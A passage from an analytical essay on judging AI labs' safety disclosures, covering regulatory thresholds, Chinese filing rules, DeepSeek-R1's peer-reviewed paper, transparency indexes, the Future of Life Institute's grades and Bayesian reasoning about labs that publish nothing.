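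A company that trains below 10²⁶ operations owes nothing under the state laws, whatever its revenue, so the revenue threshold gives relief only to companies that have already started a training run above that level. That is an odd group to relieve, because such a run probably costs tens of millions of dollars or more, and a company that can afford it can usually afford some safety tests as well. However, the company may have raised the money for chips and have very few staff to do the testing.

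California's lawmakers wrote in the same act that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that new legislation may be needed. They also told the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the definitions, so that the full duties fall on "well-resourced" developers. Revenue is a poor measure of a young AI company's resources. DeepSeek raised $15 billion, and a lab with no product can have billions of dollars and no sales.

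The department must also consider whether outsiders can verify that a company is covered. This is difficult with both current measures, since private companies rarely publish their revenue and many labs keep their training compute secret. Bommasani and colleagues, whose report for the governor influenced the law, called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and gave the number of users as another possible measure. They advised policymakers to be ready to change what a threshold measures as well as where it is set.

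A state could avoid part of the conflict between cost and safety with a lighter duty, requiring every developer above the compute threshold to list the dangerous capabilities it tested for, or to state that it tested for none. Complying would take an afternoon. The duty wouldn't make any model safer by itself, but it would distinguish labs that keep their results private from labs that have none.

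The evidence so far suggests that these laws affect large companies more than smaller ones. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), an assessment by a non-profit group that campaigns on AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It found no published framework from Z.ai or DeepSeek by June 3, 2026, when it stopped collecting evidence. It also recommended that Mistral, which is based in France and so clearly subject to European law, publish a full framework. Mistral may have sent unpublished documents to the AI Office, and the Commission had not yet gained its enforcement powers.

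### What Chinese labs file with their government

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services are binding and have been in force since August 2023. A company that offers such a service to the public in mainland China must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this includes the main chatbots. The measures do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the mainland public.

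A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks that a company should test for, in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", and the others include discrimination, commercial violations and breaches of people's rights. Companies are to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and show that at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers are acceptable.

These tests measure whether a chatbot's answers to users are acceptable, not the most the model can do. A chatbot could pass them all and still be able to find flaws in software or help a skilled user plan a dangerous experiment. The duty to file also depends on offering a service in China. If Z.ai posts weights that a company in Brazil runs for its customers, the Chinese filing for Z.ai's chatbot is of little use to either.

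The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, publishes the names of registered services but not the assessments. An outsider who finds a lab's chatbot on the list can infer that the lab ran content tests and that officials accepted them. So even a lab that has published nothing about its testing very likely did some, but the list doesn't show whether it tested for risks from cyberattacks or biological weapons.

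The Future of Life Institute gave similar weight to these rules when it assessed Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which is part of a larger company. It concluded that their ratings largely reflected the Chinese regulatory environment rather than "independent safety leadership". An assessor who credits a lab for complying with Chinese law is therefore partly grading China's regulations, and will find it hard to tell Chinese labs apart.

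### What a stock exchange listing reveals

Z.ai and MiniMax had to tell investors far more about their businesses when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Each published a prospectus, the document a company issues before selling shares to the public. Z.ai's showed that computing services made up well over half of its research and development spending in 2024. MiniMax's showed that the company had a staff of 385 at the end of September 2025 and had spent more than three times its revenue on research and development in the first nine months of that year.

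These figures help an assessor decide which excuses for missing tests to accept. MiniMax had fewer than half as many people as Z.ai, so a shortage of specialist staff is a more plausible reason at MiniMax. Lack of money is an equally weak excuse for both companies. A $2 million set of tests would have been about 1% of MiniMax's research and development spending in those nine months.

The figures for compute give the money spent over a period on training, experiments and whatever else the company includes. They are of limited help in comparing a model with a legal threshold, which requires the number of operations used to train that model.

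A prospectus must also warn investors about risks to the business, which for an AI company include harmful outputs, lawsuits and new regulation. Lawyers usually write these warnings broadly enough to cover many possible events. An investor can learn that misuse of a model might damage the company without learning whether the company has tested for it.

Z.ai's later statement to shareholders about outside cybersecurity tests is more specific than a general warning. It also deserves more trust than the same claim in a blog post, because a listed company can face legal consequences for misleading investors. But Hong Kong's investors apparently could not make Z.ai name the testers or publish the results.

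### DeepSeek-R1 and peer review

Journal reviewers can get specific answers from a developer by asking specific questions, as they did when DeepSeek submitted a paper to *Nature*. The company had released R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step, in January 2025 with open weights and a technical paper. DeepSeek submitted the paper voluntarily, but it had to satisfy the reviewers before *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version in September 2025.

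The new version disclosed the cost of training R1 for the first time. The training used 512 Nvidia H800 chips and cost $294,000. This covers only the steps that turned an existing model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, into R1. DeepSeek had already put the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million, so the two stages together cost roughly $5.9 million. Neither figure includes salaries, earlier experiments or the price of the chips. An outsider who took $294,000 as the full cost of building a model like R1 from scratch would underestimate it by a factor of at least 20.

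DeepSeek also addressed whether it had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, as OpenAI had accused it of doing. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek stated that it trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. It acknowledged that some of those web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. It denied deliberately adding such answers during the last phase of that training.

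The report from Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the transparency index discussed earlier, lists the evidence for DeepSeek's score. The first 15 items concern training data, and DeepSeek received points for only four of them, even with the supplement. One point was for naming its sources of synthetic data, because the *Nature* paper had explained how DeepSeek used its own models to generate training examples for R1. DeepSeek got no point for explaining how it acquired its data in general, because it had not made clear whether the e-books came from its own web crawling or from an existing collection, and it had not fully described the data added between V3 and R1. It also named no crawler and no supplier of licensed data. The reviewers obtained better answers on some points, but they could not inspect the data, so outsiders still have to take DeepSeek's denial on trust.

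The original paper said little about safety, but the *Nature* version compared R1 with other companies' models on six public safety benchmarks. DeepSeek rated R1's safety as moderate, about level with an earlier version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and higher when a separate system screened the conversation. People who download the weights don't automatically get that system, so the lower rating applies to them.

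DeepSeek also warned that attackers could trick R1 into giving dangerous instructions, that the model's better reasoning could make those instructions more workable, and that users could weaken its safeguards by training it further. DeepSeek published this frank account of an open-weight model's risks eight months after releasing R1.

DeepSeek must have had the cost figures it later published in January 2025, because they come from records of the training itself. Z.ai must also have known its staff numbers and research spending before its listing. The companies published this information once an investor or a reviewer required it.

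DeepSeek must have run at least part of its safety comparison after it released R1, because one of the models compared, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out a month later, in February 2025. It may have been repeating tests it had done before the launch, or it may have tested R1 this way only because it wanted to publish in *Nature*. The paper is good evidence that DeepSeek could run such tests and was willing to report a mediocre result, but weak evidence about what DeepSeek knew when it decided to post the weights.

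The benchmarks also mainly measured which requests R1 would refuse and whether its answers were harmful. They did not measure how much R1 would help someone trying to make a biological weapon, compared with a search engine. None of the public documents required from Z.ai, MiniMax or DeepSeek includes that information about their models. Neither the exchange nor the journal had a rule requiring it, and the state laws that come closest require it only from companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

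## What counts of published documents show

Labs also publish some safety information that no law, stock exchange or journal requires. Researchers measure how much by auditing public documents. They choose a group of companies, list facts (called indicators) that each could disclose, search for those facts, and count the ones they find. Every step affects the result. A lab they leave out gets no score. If they overlook a document, perhaps because it is in Chinese, the lab looks more secretive than it is. Even a perfect search would measure only what labs disclose, which may not match what they do.

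### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies

Researchers from Stanford and other universities have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index, one of the few audits that follow AI companies over time, three times since 2023. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover the data, computing and other resources that go into a model, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its distribution and use. Companies can earn points for disclosures as specific as the name of their web crawler, the amount of water they used in training, or how they organise their staff.

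Only 11 of the 100 indicators deal directly with testing a model for dangers and protecting against them, so a company that disclosed nothing on those 11 could still score 89 out of 100. Five of the 11 cover risks and include whether the company tested for them before release and which outsiders evaluated the model. Five cover safeguards, including measures to prevent theft of the weights. One covers whether the company has disclosed risk thresholds. A few other indicators, such as those on whistleblowers and misuse incidents, also matter for safety.

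The points don't depend on the results, either. A company earns the point for risk evaluation by testing its model before release and publishing the findings at release, even if they are alarming. Someone assessing safety will therefore learn more from a lab's answers on those 11 indicators than from its total score.

Even full points on risk would not show that a company's tests were good. Wan and colleagues found that companies evaluated their main models extensively but often explained little about their methods and gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. Only some let outside evaluators examine a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. That overlap matters because a model that has already seen a question may answer it well from memory.

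The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was just under 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. Part of the drop comes from changes to the index, which added new indicators and made several old ones harder to satisfy. It also covered four companies for the first time: DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without them, the average would have been about 49.

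Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven did worse in 2025. Only IBM and Writer improved, and Writer, a smaller lab, raised its score considerably even though the index had become harder.

### Smaller labs at both ends of the ranking

IBM came first in 2025 with 95 points, the highest score in any edition. Two smaller labs, Writer and AI21, came next. AI21 scored 66, and the top three averaged 78, so Writer scored about 73. Mistral, Midjourney and xAI scored lowest, with an average of 15. DeepSeek scored 32, which put it in the middle group, next to Meta and not far below OpenAI.

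The five smaller labs (Writer, AI21, DeepSeek, Mistral and Midjourney) averaged about 40 points, and the eight larger companies about 41. Size alone doesn't explain why some companies say so little, but the sample is too small to show that size has no effect. Scores vary so much within each group that the comparison could easily have missed a real 20-point difference between small and large companies. The five are also better known than most smaller labs.

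Changes over time also suggest that size isn't the main factor, since labs have become much more or less open without moving from one size group to the other. AI21's score rose from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025 while it remained a small company. Mistral's score fell by 37 points in a single year, more than two-thirds of its 2024 score.

Four of the five smaller labs scored in the top three or the bottom three, compared with two of the eight larger companies. Wan and colleagues also noticed that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the five companies they scored that belong to an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, all finished in the middle. They suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a very high one. A smaller lab may worry less about embarrassment because fewer people are watching, and a high score may help it more if it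 is trying to win over cautious business customers. That would explain why most of the smaller labs finished near the top or the bottom, but it is a guess based on a handful of companies.

Labs of every size keep some of the same information secret. Mistral and Midjourney earned no points for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and architecture, and neither did Amazon, Google, OpenAI or xAI.

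### Customers, effort, open weights and country

The same scores can test several other explanations. The averages below are approximate because some are based on published group averages rather than each company's exact score.

| Group | Companies | Average score | Smaller labs in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells mainly to businesses | 4 | About 68 | AI21, Writer |
| Sells to consumers or to both | 9 | About 29 | DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral |
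| Prepared its own report | 7 | Above 50 | AI21, Writer |
| Researchers gathered the information | 6 | Below 30 | DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral |
| Main model has open weights | 5 | About 50 | AI21, DeepSeek |
| Main model is closed | 8 | About 35 | Midjourney, Mistral, Writer |
| Based in the United States | 9 | About 43 | Midjourney, Writer |
| Based elsewhere | 4 | About 35 | AI21, DeepSeek, Mistral |

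The type of customer makes the largest difference, but that difference depends partly on how the researchers classified each company. They did not count Mistral as selling mainly to businesses, although much of its trade is with them. Moving Mistral into the business group would lower that group's average to about 58, still far above the average of about 30 for the rest.

According to Stanford CRFM, companies that sell mainly to businesses earned around five times as many points as the others on indicators about the resources used to build a model, an especially wide gap. Those indicators cover training data, labour and compute, so the extra points are little help in assessing severe dangers.

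The high scores of companies that prepared their own reports are harder to interpret. Their staff may know where to find information that outsiders would miss, but companies that are already open are also more likely to agree to write a report.

Changes in the companies' scores suggest that writing its own report matters less to a company's score than the averages imply. Mistral and Anthropic wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, and their scores fell by 37 and 5 points respectively. Meta's score fell by 29 points even though it wrote its own report in both years.

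All four companies that sell mainly to businesses wrote their own reports, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Google, Meta and OpenAI also wrote reports, but they have many consumer customers and finished in the middle group, which averaged 36, so writing a report isn't enough to get a score like IBM's. Among the smaller labs, the two explanations can't be separated at all, because AI21 and Writer sell mainly to businesses and wrote reports, while the other three did neither.

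In 2025, 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. As more companies refuse, the scores depend more on what the researchers can find themselves.

Developers of open models scored higher on average, but IBM accounts for most of that lead. The other four developers of open models (AI21, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba) averaged about 39, slightly below the average for all 13 companies. Companies decide separately whether to release a model and whether to explain it, and DeepSeek has been much more willing to release its models than to explain them.

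A company's country explains even less about its score. American companies scored somewhat higher on average, but the two lowest scores were also American. The four companies from elsewhere scored very differently, with AI21 at 66 and Mistral at about 17. The two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba, both scored poorly, but two companies are too few to say much about China. DeepSeek, the smaller of the two, scored six points higher than Alibaba.

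### Who has published a safety framework

A count of safety frameworks gives a very different ranking. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish one, and four more joined them later. METR, a non-profit that studies the dangers of AI models, lists twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025 in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). At least eight of the twenty companies that made the promise had therefore not yet kept it.

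The twelve were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Cohere and Magic, an American start-up that builds AI for writing software, are smaller labs. Naver is a large South Korean internet company and G42 is a technology group in Abu Dhabi, so their frameworks are weak evidence of what a small company can manage. Mistral and the five smaller Chinese labs were not on the list.

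IBM, Writer and AI21 had the three highest scores in the transparency index, but none of them was on the list of companies with published frameworks. xAI was on the list, although it tied for the lowest score in the index. An assessor who counted only frameworks would therefore rank xAI above Writer, the reverse of their order in the index.

The two counts give different results because they measure different things. Much of the index is about data, compute and customers, and a company can answer most of those questions from its records. A framework concerns severe dangers a model might pose in future. A company that sells modest models to businesses may see no need for one, even if it is open about everything else.

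Cohere and Magic have each written a framework, so a small lab can do it. Writing a policy takes far less money and staff than running the tests it describes, so a shortage of either is a weak excuse for not having one. A lab may have other reasons, such as not wanting critics to hold it to its promises later.

A published safety framework is weak evidence that a lab tests its models well. METR noted in 2024 that every framework it had studied set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company must take further precautions. A lab whose models are far below those levels can publish a strict framework and not have to take those precautions for years.

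### Test results for 857 Chinese models

In October 2026, SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, published a count of safety test results for 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released between 2021 and September 15, 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). SemiAnalysis could match a safety result to a specific model for only 31 of them. For 9 of the 31, the result was available by launch. It found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models, or about 95%. The remaining 13 presumably had some safety information that did not meet its definition of a result.

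Five of the nine companies are smaller labs: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. The other four, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, are large. The 3.6% figure covers all nine together, so it can't show how often the smaller labs publish. For instance, if the five had released 200 of the 857 models, their rate could be anywhere from zero to about 15%, depending on how many of the 31 results were theirs.

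The Indian Express reports that SemiAnalysis counted as results only specific findings about a named model, such as how often it produces harmful content, how well it resists attempts to get around its safeguards, or whether it has dangerous capabilities. A general claim that a company had evaluated a model did not count. For example, Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has a public document describing safety evaluations, simulated attacks and internal systems for managing risk. Outsiders can't check any of these claims without results for a particular model.

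This strictness is reasonable, because otherwise a company could earn credit for a single sentence. But SemiAnalysis applied the same rule to every version of a model, which greatly affects the percentages. According to Arab48, SemiAnalysis did not extend results for a company's main model to other sizes and versions. If a lab releases a model in eight sizes and publishes thorough tests of only the largest, its rate is 12.5%, while a lab that releases only one size and publishes the same tests has a rate of 100%.

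Testing only the largest version isn't always enough, because a smaller one may refuse fewer dangerous requests. Even so, the two labs' rates would exaggerate the difference between them. SemiAnalysis itself warned against using the companies' percentages to rank their safety, because the companies name and count their versions differently.

The figure is also a weaker guide to current practice because the review goes back to 2021. It includes many models that were too weak to help much with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and 116 of the 857 were research models rather than products. A missing test matters far more for GLM-5.2 than for a model from five years ago, but both count equally in the figure.

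Another SemiAnalysis finding avoids most of these problems. According to The Indian Express, SemiAnalysis concluded that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. The number of small or old models doesn't affect this finding, which concerns the dangers that matter most to an assessor. However, it could be true even if a lab had published tests of one danger but not the other two.

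Of the 31 models with a published result, 22 had no results available at launch. Late results, such as DeepSeek's for R1, are better than none, but a customer choosing a model at launch can't use them.

SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American companies. The Chinese count includes every small and experimental release, so comparing it with the safety reports on OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's major models would be misleading. A fair comparison would apply the same definition to every American model since 2021, and the American rate might be much lower than those reports suggest.

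The review does help show how much can be inferred when a Chinese lab publishes nothing about a model. If developers had carefully tested half of the 857 models, and all 31 published results came from that half, about 48% of the 826 models without a result would still have been carefully tested. A missing result would therefore lower an assessor's estimate of the chance that a model was carefully tested by only two percentage points, because almost every model lacks a published result. This makes it very weak evidence about whether one of these models is safer than another.

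A search of company documents would also miss some tests. In July 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, released evaluations of two DeepSeek models, four from Z.ai and nine from Alibaba, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. It rated one of the 15 models as a controllable risk, three as low risk and nine as medium risk.

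CAICT tested 15 models, including two from DeepSeek, but has kept the companies anonymous in most of the results it reports. Where it does not say which rating belongs to which model, readers cannot tell whether DeepSeek's models are among the safest or the riskiest. An audit of company documents would give neither DeepSeek model any credit for these tests.

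## What questionnaires and grades show, and how they treat silence

An assessor who can't find a lab's test results can ask the lab for them. The Future of Life Institute does this for its AI Safety Index, then has outside experts grade each company on its answers and on the public record. The fourth edition, from July 2026, covers nine companies, three of them smaller labs. On a scale where an A is worth 4.0, Z.ai scored 0.88, DeepSeek 0.47, and Mistral, which came last, 0.33. Even the top company, Anthropic, got only 2.66, a C+. These scores are not simply measurements of danger, because only part of each score comes from tests of a model, and much of the rest reflects documents that the institute looked for and didn't find.

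### How a company gets its grade

The index has 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. The institute's staff gather evidence for each indicator from company documents, press reports and published benchmark scores. On April 20, 2026, they also emailed the companies a 35-question survey. Sixteen questions are about whistleblowing, six about outside testing before release, and three about how a company uses its models internally.

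Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best. The indicators within a domain had no fixed weights, so one reviewer could grade a company mainly on its good test scores and another mainly on its missing policies. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain and then averaged the six domain grades. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

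Small differences in the final score mean very little. Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba scored 0.87. If five reviewers graded a domain and one of them lowered a company's grade from D to D-, that company's overall score would fall by 0.01.

A company can also get an F in a domain where some reviewers graded it higher, because any average below about 0.7 counts as an F. Z.ai has an F in three domains, but its overall score is too high for all three averages to be zero, so at least one reviewer must have given it a better grade in at least one of them.

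Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute and several reviewers have serious concerns about advanced AI. Strict reviewers would lower everyone's grades, but that wouldn't obviously favour Z.ai over Mistral. The choice of domains may matter more. One of the six domains covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and all three smaller labs got an F in it, as did Meta, Alibaba and xAI.

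### Which smaller labs get a grade

The Future of Life Institute chose companies mainly by how capable their models were, using the April 11, 2026 rankings on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). It also considered whether each company was still investing in frontier models. It wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, which probably explains why it included Mistral. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its continued investment.

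These rules left out Moonshot, despite its highly ranked models, along with MiniMax, StepFun, Cohere and Writer. They also exclude Safe Superintelligence and any other lab that has never released a model. Mistral therefore ranked last among only nine companies, and the labs without a grade could be better or worse.

### Low marks that come from test results

| Domain | Z.ai | DeepSeek | Mistral | Main basis for these three marks |
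|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current harms | C- | D- | F | Benchmark results, with incidents, privacy and military work |
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | Few or no published evaluations |
| Safety frameworks | D- | F | F | No published framework; some credit for pledges |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | Little evidence of a strategy |
| Governance and accountability | F | F | F | Little evidence of any kind |
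| Information sharing | D | D- | D- | What the company discloses |
| Overall score | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.33 | Average of the six domains |

Current harms is the only domain where test results count for much of the grade. The institute took scores from four outside benchmarks. HELM Safety combines five tests, including ones for resistance to harmful requests and to social bias. AIR-Bench has 5,694 requests that a model should refuse under government rules or company policies. TrustLLM covers qualities such as truthfulness and privacy, and the Center for AI Safety's dashboard combines six tests, including one for honesty under pressure. Eight of the nine companies had results.

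| Benchmark | Z.ai GLM-5.1 | DeepSeek V4 | Mistral Large 3 | Best of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety (higher is better) | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.98 (Alibaba) |
| AIR-Bench (higher is better) | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.94 (Z.ai) |
| TrustLLM (higher is better) | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.62 (Anthropic) |
| Center for AI Safety (lower is better) | 54.5 | 60.2 | 69.3 | 34.8 (Anthropic) |

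Evidence supports Mistral's F in this domain. Its model came last on all four benchmarks, and the Future of Life Institute advised the company to improve its weak results.

Mistral's score on BBQ, the bias test within HELM Safety, may be misleading, though. Mistral scored 0.14, while random guessing would score about 0.33 because each question has three possible answers. The scoring accepts only exact matches, so the model may have lost points for badly formatted answers as well as biased ones. Without BBQ, its HELM average would rise from 0.67 to about 0.8. That would not change its AIR-Bench result, where it refused only 40% of the requests.

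Z.ai did much better. Its GLM-5.1 had the highest AIR-Bench score of the eight models, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But GLM-5.1 also had by far the lowest score (0.46) on XSTest, which checks whether a model balances caution with helpfulness, so it may refuse too readily.

The Center for AI Safety's dashboard also includes expert-level virology questions that a model should refuse because the answers could help someone cause harm. Lower scores are better, and each score appears to be the percentage of questions the model failed to refuse. Models from DeepSeek and Mistral scored 100, and Z.ai's scored 98.4. Anthropic's model scored 42.3, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.5. At least one of the largest developers therefore shares this weakness, which matters a great deal for the risk of biological weapons.

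Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-source efforts, because companies that use its open-weight models can add the safety controls they need. This is a fair criticism of the tests, since a bank that adds its own filter may have a safer system than the one the benchmarks measured. But it doesn't explain why Mistral came last, because Z.ai and DeepSeek also release their weights and both scored higher. Releasing weights also doesn't prevent a company from publishing a safety framework.

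### Low marks that come from missing documents

The risk assessment domain covers what a company did to look for dangers in its main model. In its grading sheets for DeepSeek and Mistral, the Future of Life Institute entered "not mentioned", or something similar, for every kind of test. All three smaller labs got an F, which the institute defines in this domain as "No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled." "No credible assessment" roughly fits a company that has published nothing, but no reviewer could check from a blank entry whether serious harm is uncontrolled.

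Z.ai's entry is slightly fuller. It says that Z.ai released the same version of GLM-5 that had gone through its final safety evaluations, but gives no details of those evaluations. Z.ai had also published a score of 43.2% for GLM-5 on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws in real software. The institute noted the score but didn't treat it as risk assessment. Anthropic's entry does list CyberGym among its cyber evaluations, but Anthropic had used the test to judge danger, while Z.ai had reported it as a measure of ability. A lab can therefore get little credit for publishing a relevant score because of how it presents the result.

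The institute sometimes treats missing information as a definite no. It concluded that no company had run human uplift trials, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without a model's help, on its main model. The grading sheets support this directly for Anthropic, whose tests of Claude Opus 4.7 did not include such a trial. For the smaller labs, the entry is only "not mentioned", so the conclusion is an inference. It is probably right, since these trials are expensive and a lab that had run one would have good reason to advertise it.

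Reviewers also disagreed about how to treat missing evidence. On governance, some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. All three got an F. Alibaba scored higher, with a D-, even though reviewers cited a documented case of retaliation against a whistleblower who reported a sexual assault. Other evidence may have raised Alibaba's grade.

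Reviewers had no safety framework to grade from any of the three smaller labs, so they gave some credit for signing voluntary pledges and a little more to Z.ai for having a dedicated safety team. Z.ai and DeepSeek had signed the same Chinese pledge, so the safety team may explain why Z.ai received a D- and DeepSeek an F.

The institute acknowledges that it struggles to distinguish between "poor transparency and poor strategy and implementation" because companies control what they disclose. It also can't verify what companies say and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It left out some subjects, such as spending on the security of model weights, because companies rarely disclose anything about them. When no company discloses anything about a subject, the institute may leave it out of the index, and nobody loses marks. A small lab is more likely to lose marks on subjects where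 its larger rivals publish information and it doesn't.

### What Z.ai's answers added

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai returned the survey, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, because two of the four that did not respond are large companies, and xAI had answered earlier editions.

The five companies that answered also have the five highest scores. Answering may have raised their scores, or companies with more to report may have been more willing to answer. Z.ai scored only 0.01 higher than Alibaba, which didn't answer, so answering can't have helped Z.ai much unless it would otherwise have scored well below Alibaba.

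Z.ai's most useful answer was that it had not commissioned any outside testing of GLM-5 before release. An assessor relying on public documents could have said only that they had found no such testing. Few companies would volunteer this, and Z.ai got no obvious reward for doing so. It received an F for risk assessment, as did DeepSeek and Mistral.

The Future of Life Institute also credited Z.ai with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure" and with measures against threats from its internal use of models. The survey asks about both subjects, so the institute probably relied on Z.ai's answers. The grading sheets include one detailed answer about emergencies, in which a company says it can return to an earlier version of a model worldwide within 12 hours and had tested this in the past year. The sheets list this answer under Alibaba, which did not return the survey. It may be Z.ai's,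 but an assessor shouldn't credit either company with it until the institute confirms whose it is.

Z.ai's survey answer about outside testing seems to conflict with its later statement to shareholders about independent cybersecurity tests before release. Both could be true, because the survey answer was about GLM-5 and Z.ai may have brought in testers for a later model such as GLM-5.2. Outside teams may also have tested GLM-5 without a commission from Z.ai, or one of the statements may be loosely worded. Z.ai could resolve this by saying who tested which model and when.

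### Three ways to treat a missing answer

DeepSeek and Mistral gave no answer about outside testing, so an assessor has to decide how to treat the gap.

Counting silence as zero is simple and rewards companies that publish, but it gives the same score to a lab that tested its model privately and one that did no testing.

Zeros can be misleading even in ordinary benchmark tables. The institute's table for HELM Safety gives Gemini 3.1 Pro a score of 0.00 on BBQ. The model's overall average of 0.87 matches the average of its other four scores, so the zero probably stands for a missing result. Counting the zero would lower Gemini's average to 0.70, close to Mistral's.

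Lower scores are better on the Center for AI Safety's dashboard. Alibaba's model has no result on one of the six tests, so the dashboard averages the other five. Counting the missing result as zero would lift Alibaba from fifth place to third.

An assessor can bound the answer by working it out twice, once assuming that every silent company did the work and once assuming that none did. The truth must lie between the two results.

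Among the nine companies in the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had outsiders test their main models before release. Z.ai said it had commissioned no such tests, and the other four gave no information. The share that arranged outside tests is therefore between 44% and 89%. If Z.ai had also stayed silent, the upper limit would be 100%. For the three smaller labs alone, the share is between zero and 67%, and without Z.ai's answer the upper limit would again be 100%.

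Bounds are much less informative when nearly every developer is silent. SemiAnalysis reviewed nine large and small Chinese developers and found published results for 3.6% of releases. If those results are genuine, the share of releases that developers tested lies between 3.6% and 100%, which hardly helps anyone choose a model. Bounds also can't rank DeepSeek against Mistral on outside testing, because either lab could have done it.

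**Use Bayes' rule.** An assessor can get a narrower answer by estimating how often labs that test their models publish the results. Let p be the chance, before looking, that a lab tested its model, and let q be the chance that a lab publishes its results if it did test. Assume that a lab with no tests publishes no results. If the lab turns out to have published nothing, the chance that it tested is:

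p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

If we assume a 50% chance that a lab tested, its silence lowers that chance to 44% when labs that test publish 20% of the time, and to 9% when they publish 90% of the time.

The disclosure-cost model suggests that q is lower for small labs, but q also depends on the subject. A public bug bounty pays outsiders for finding faults, so it works only if researchers hear about it. The institute found none at Z.ai, DeepSeek or Mistral, which is strong evidence that none exists. A lab can test a model for cyber capabilities without telling anyone, so the absence of published results is much weaker evidence that it ran no tests.

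An assessor who knows how many releases have published results can't choose p and q independently. For the Chinese releases, the share tested multiplied by the share of tested releases with published results must equal 3.6%. The table shows some combinations that fit.

| Tested releases with published results | All releases tested | Silent releases tested |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 18% | 15% |
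| 7.2% | 50% | 48% |
| 3.6% | 100% | 100% |

If developers had tested half of the releases and published 20% of those results, SemiAnalysis would have found results for 10% of releases, nearly three times as many as it did. An assessor who trusts the 20% figure should therefore start with an 18% chance that one of these releases was tested, instead of 50%, and lower it only to 15% if no results were published. These figures are only a rough guide to a new model from a smaller lab.

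Silence in response to a survey needs a slightly different calculation, because a lab that did no testing can answer too. If, to use invented numbers, 60% of labs with outside tests would answer, and 30% of labs without them would answer and admit it, then silence lowers the chance that a lab had outside tests from 50% to 36%. If labs without tests never answered, the chance would fall to 29%. The more willing labs are to answer no, as Z.ai did, the less strongly silence from the others suggests that they had no outside tests.

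### Should silence count as failure?

The main argument for scoring silence as failure is that the lab has the evidence and outsiders don't. DeepSeek could say in a few minutes whether anyone outside the company tested V4, while an outsider might never find out. Drug regulators also put the burden of proof on the company. A drug maker that submits no trial results doesn't get approval, even if nobody has shown that the drug is dangerous.

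Scoring silence as failure also avoids penalizing companies for honest answers. If the institute had ignored unanswered questions, Z.ai could have lost marks for admitting that it commissioned no outside tests, while DeepSeek lost nothing by staying silent. Labs with unfavorable answers would then score higher by ignoring the survey.

It is less clear that low grades make labs more open. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that companies showed little or no interest in the survey at first, but that more than half now take part and that it was affecting their internal discussions. But he has an interest in saying so. xAI has stopped answering the survey, and participation in Stanford's transparency index fell sharply in 2025. Staying silent can also do little to lower the grades of a lab that already has an F in five of six domains.

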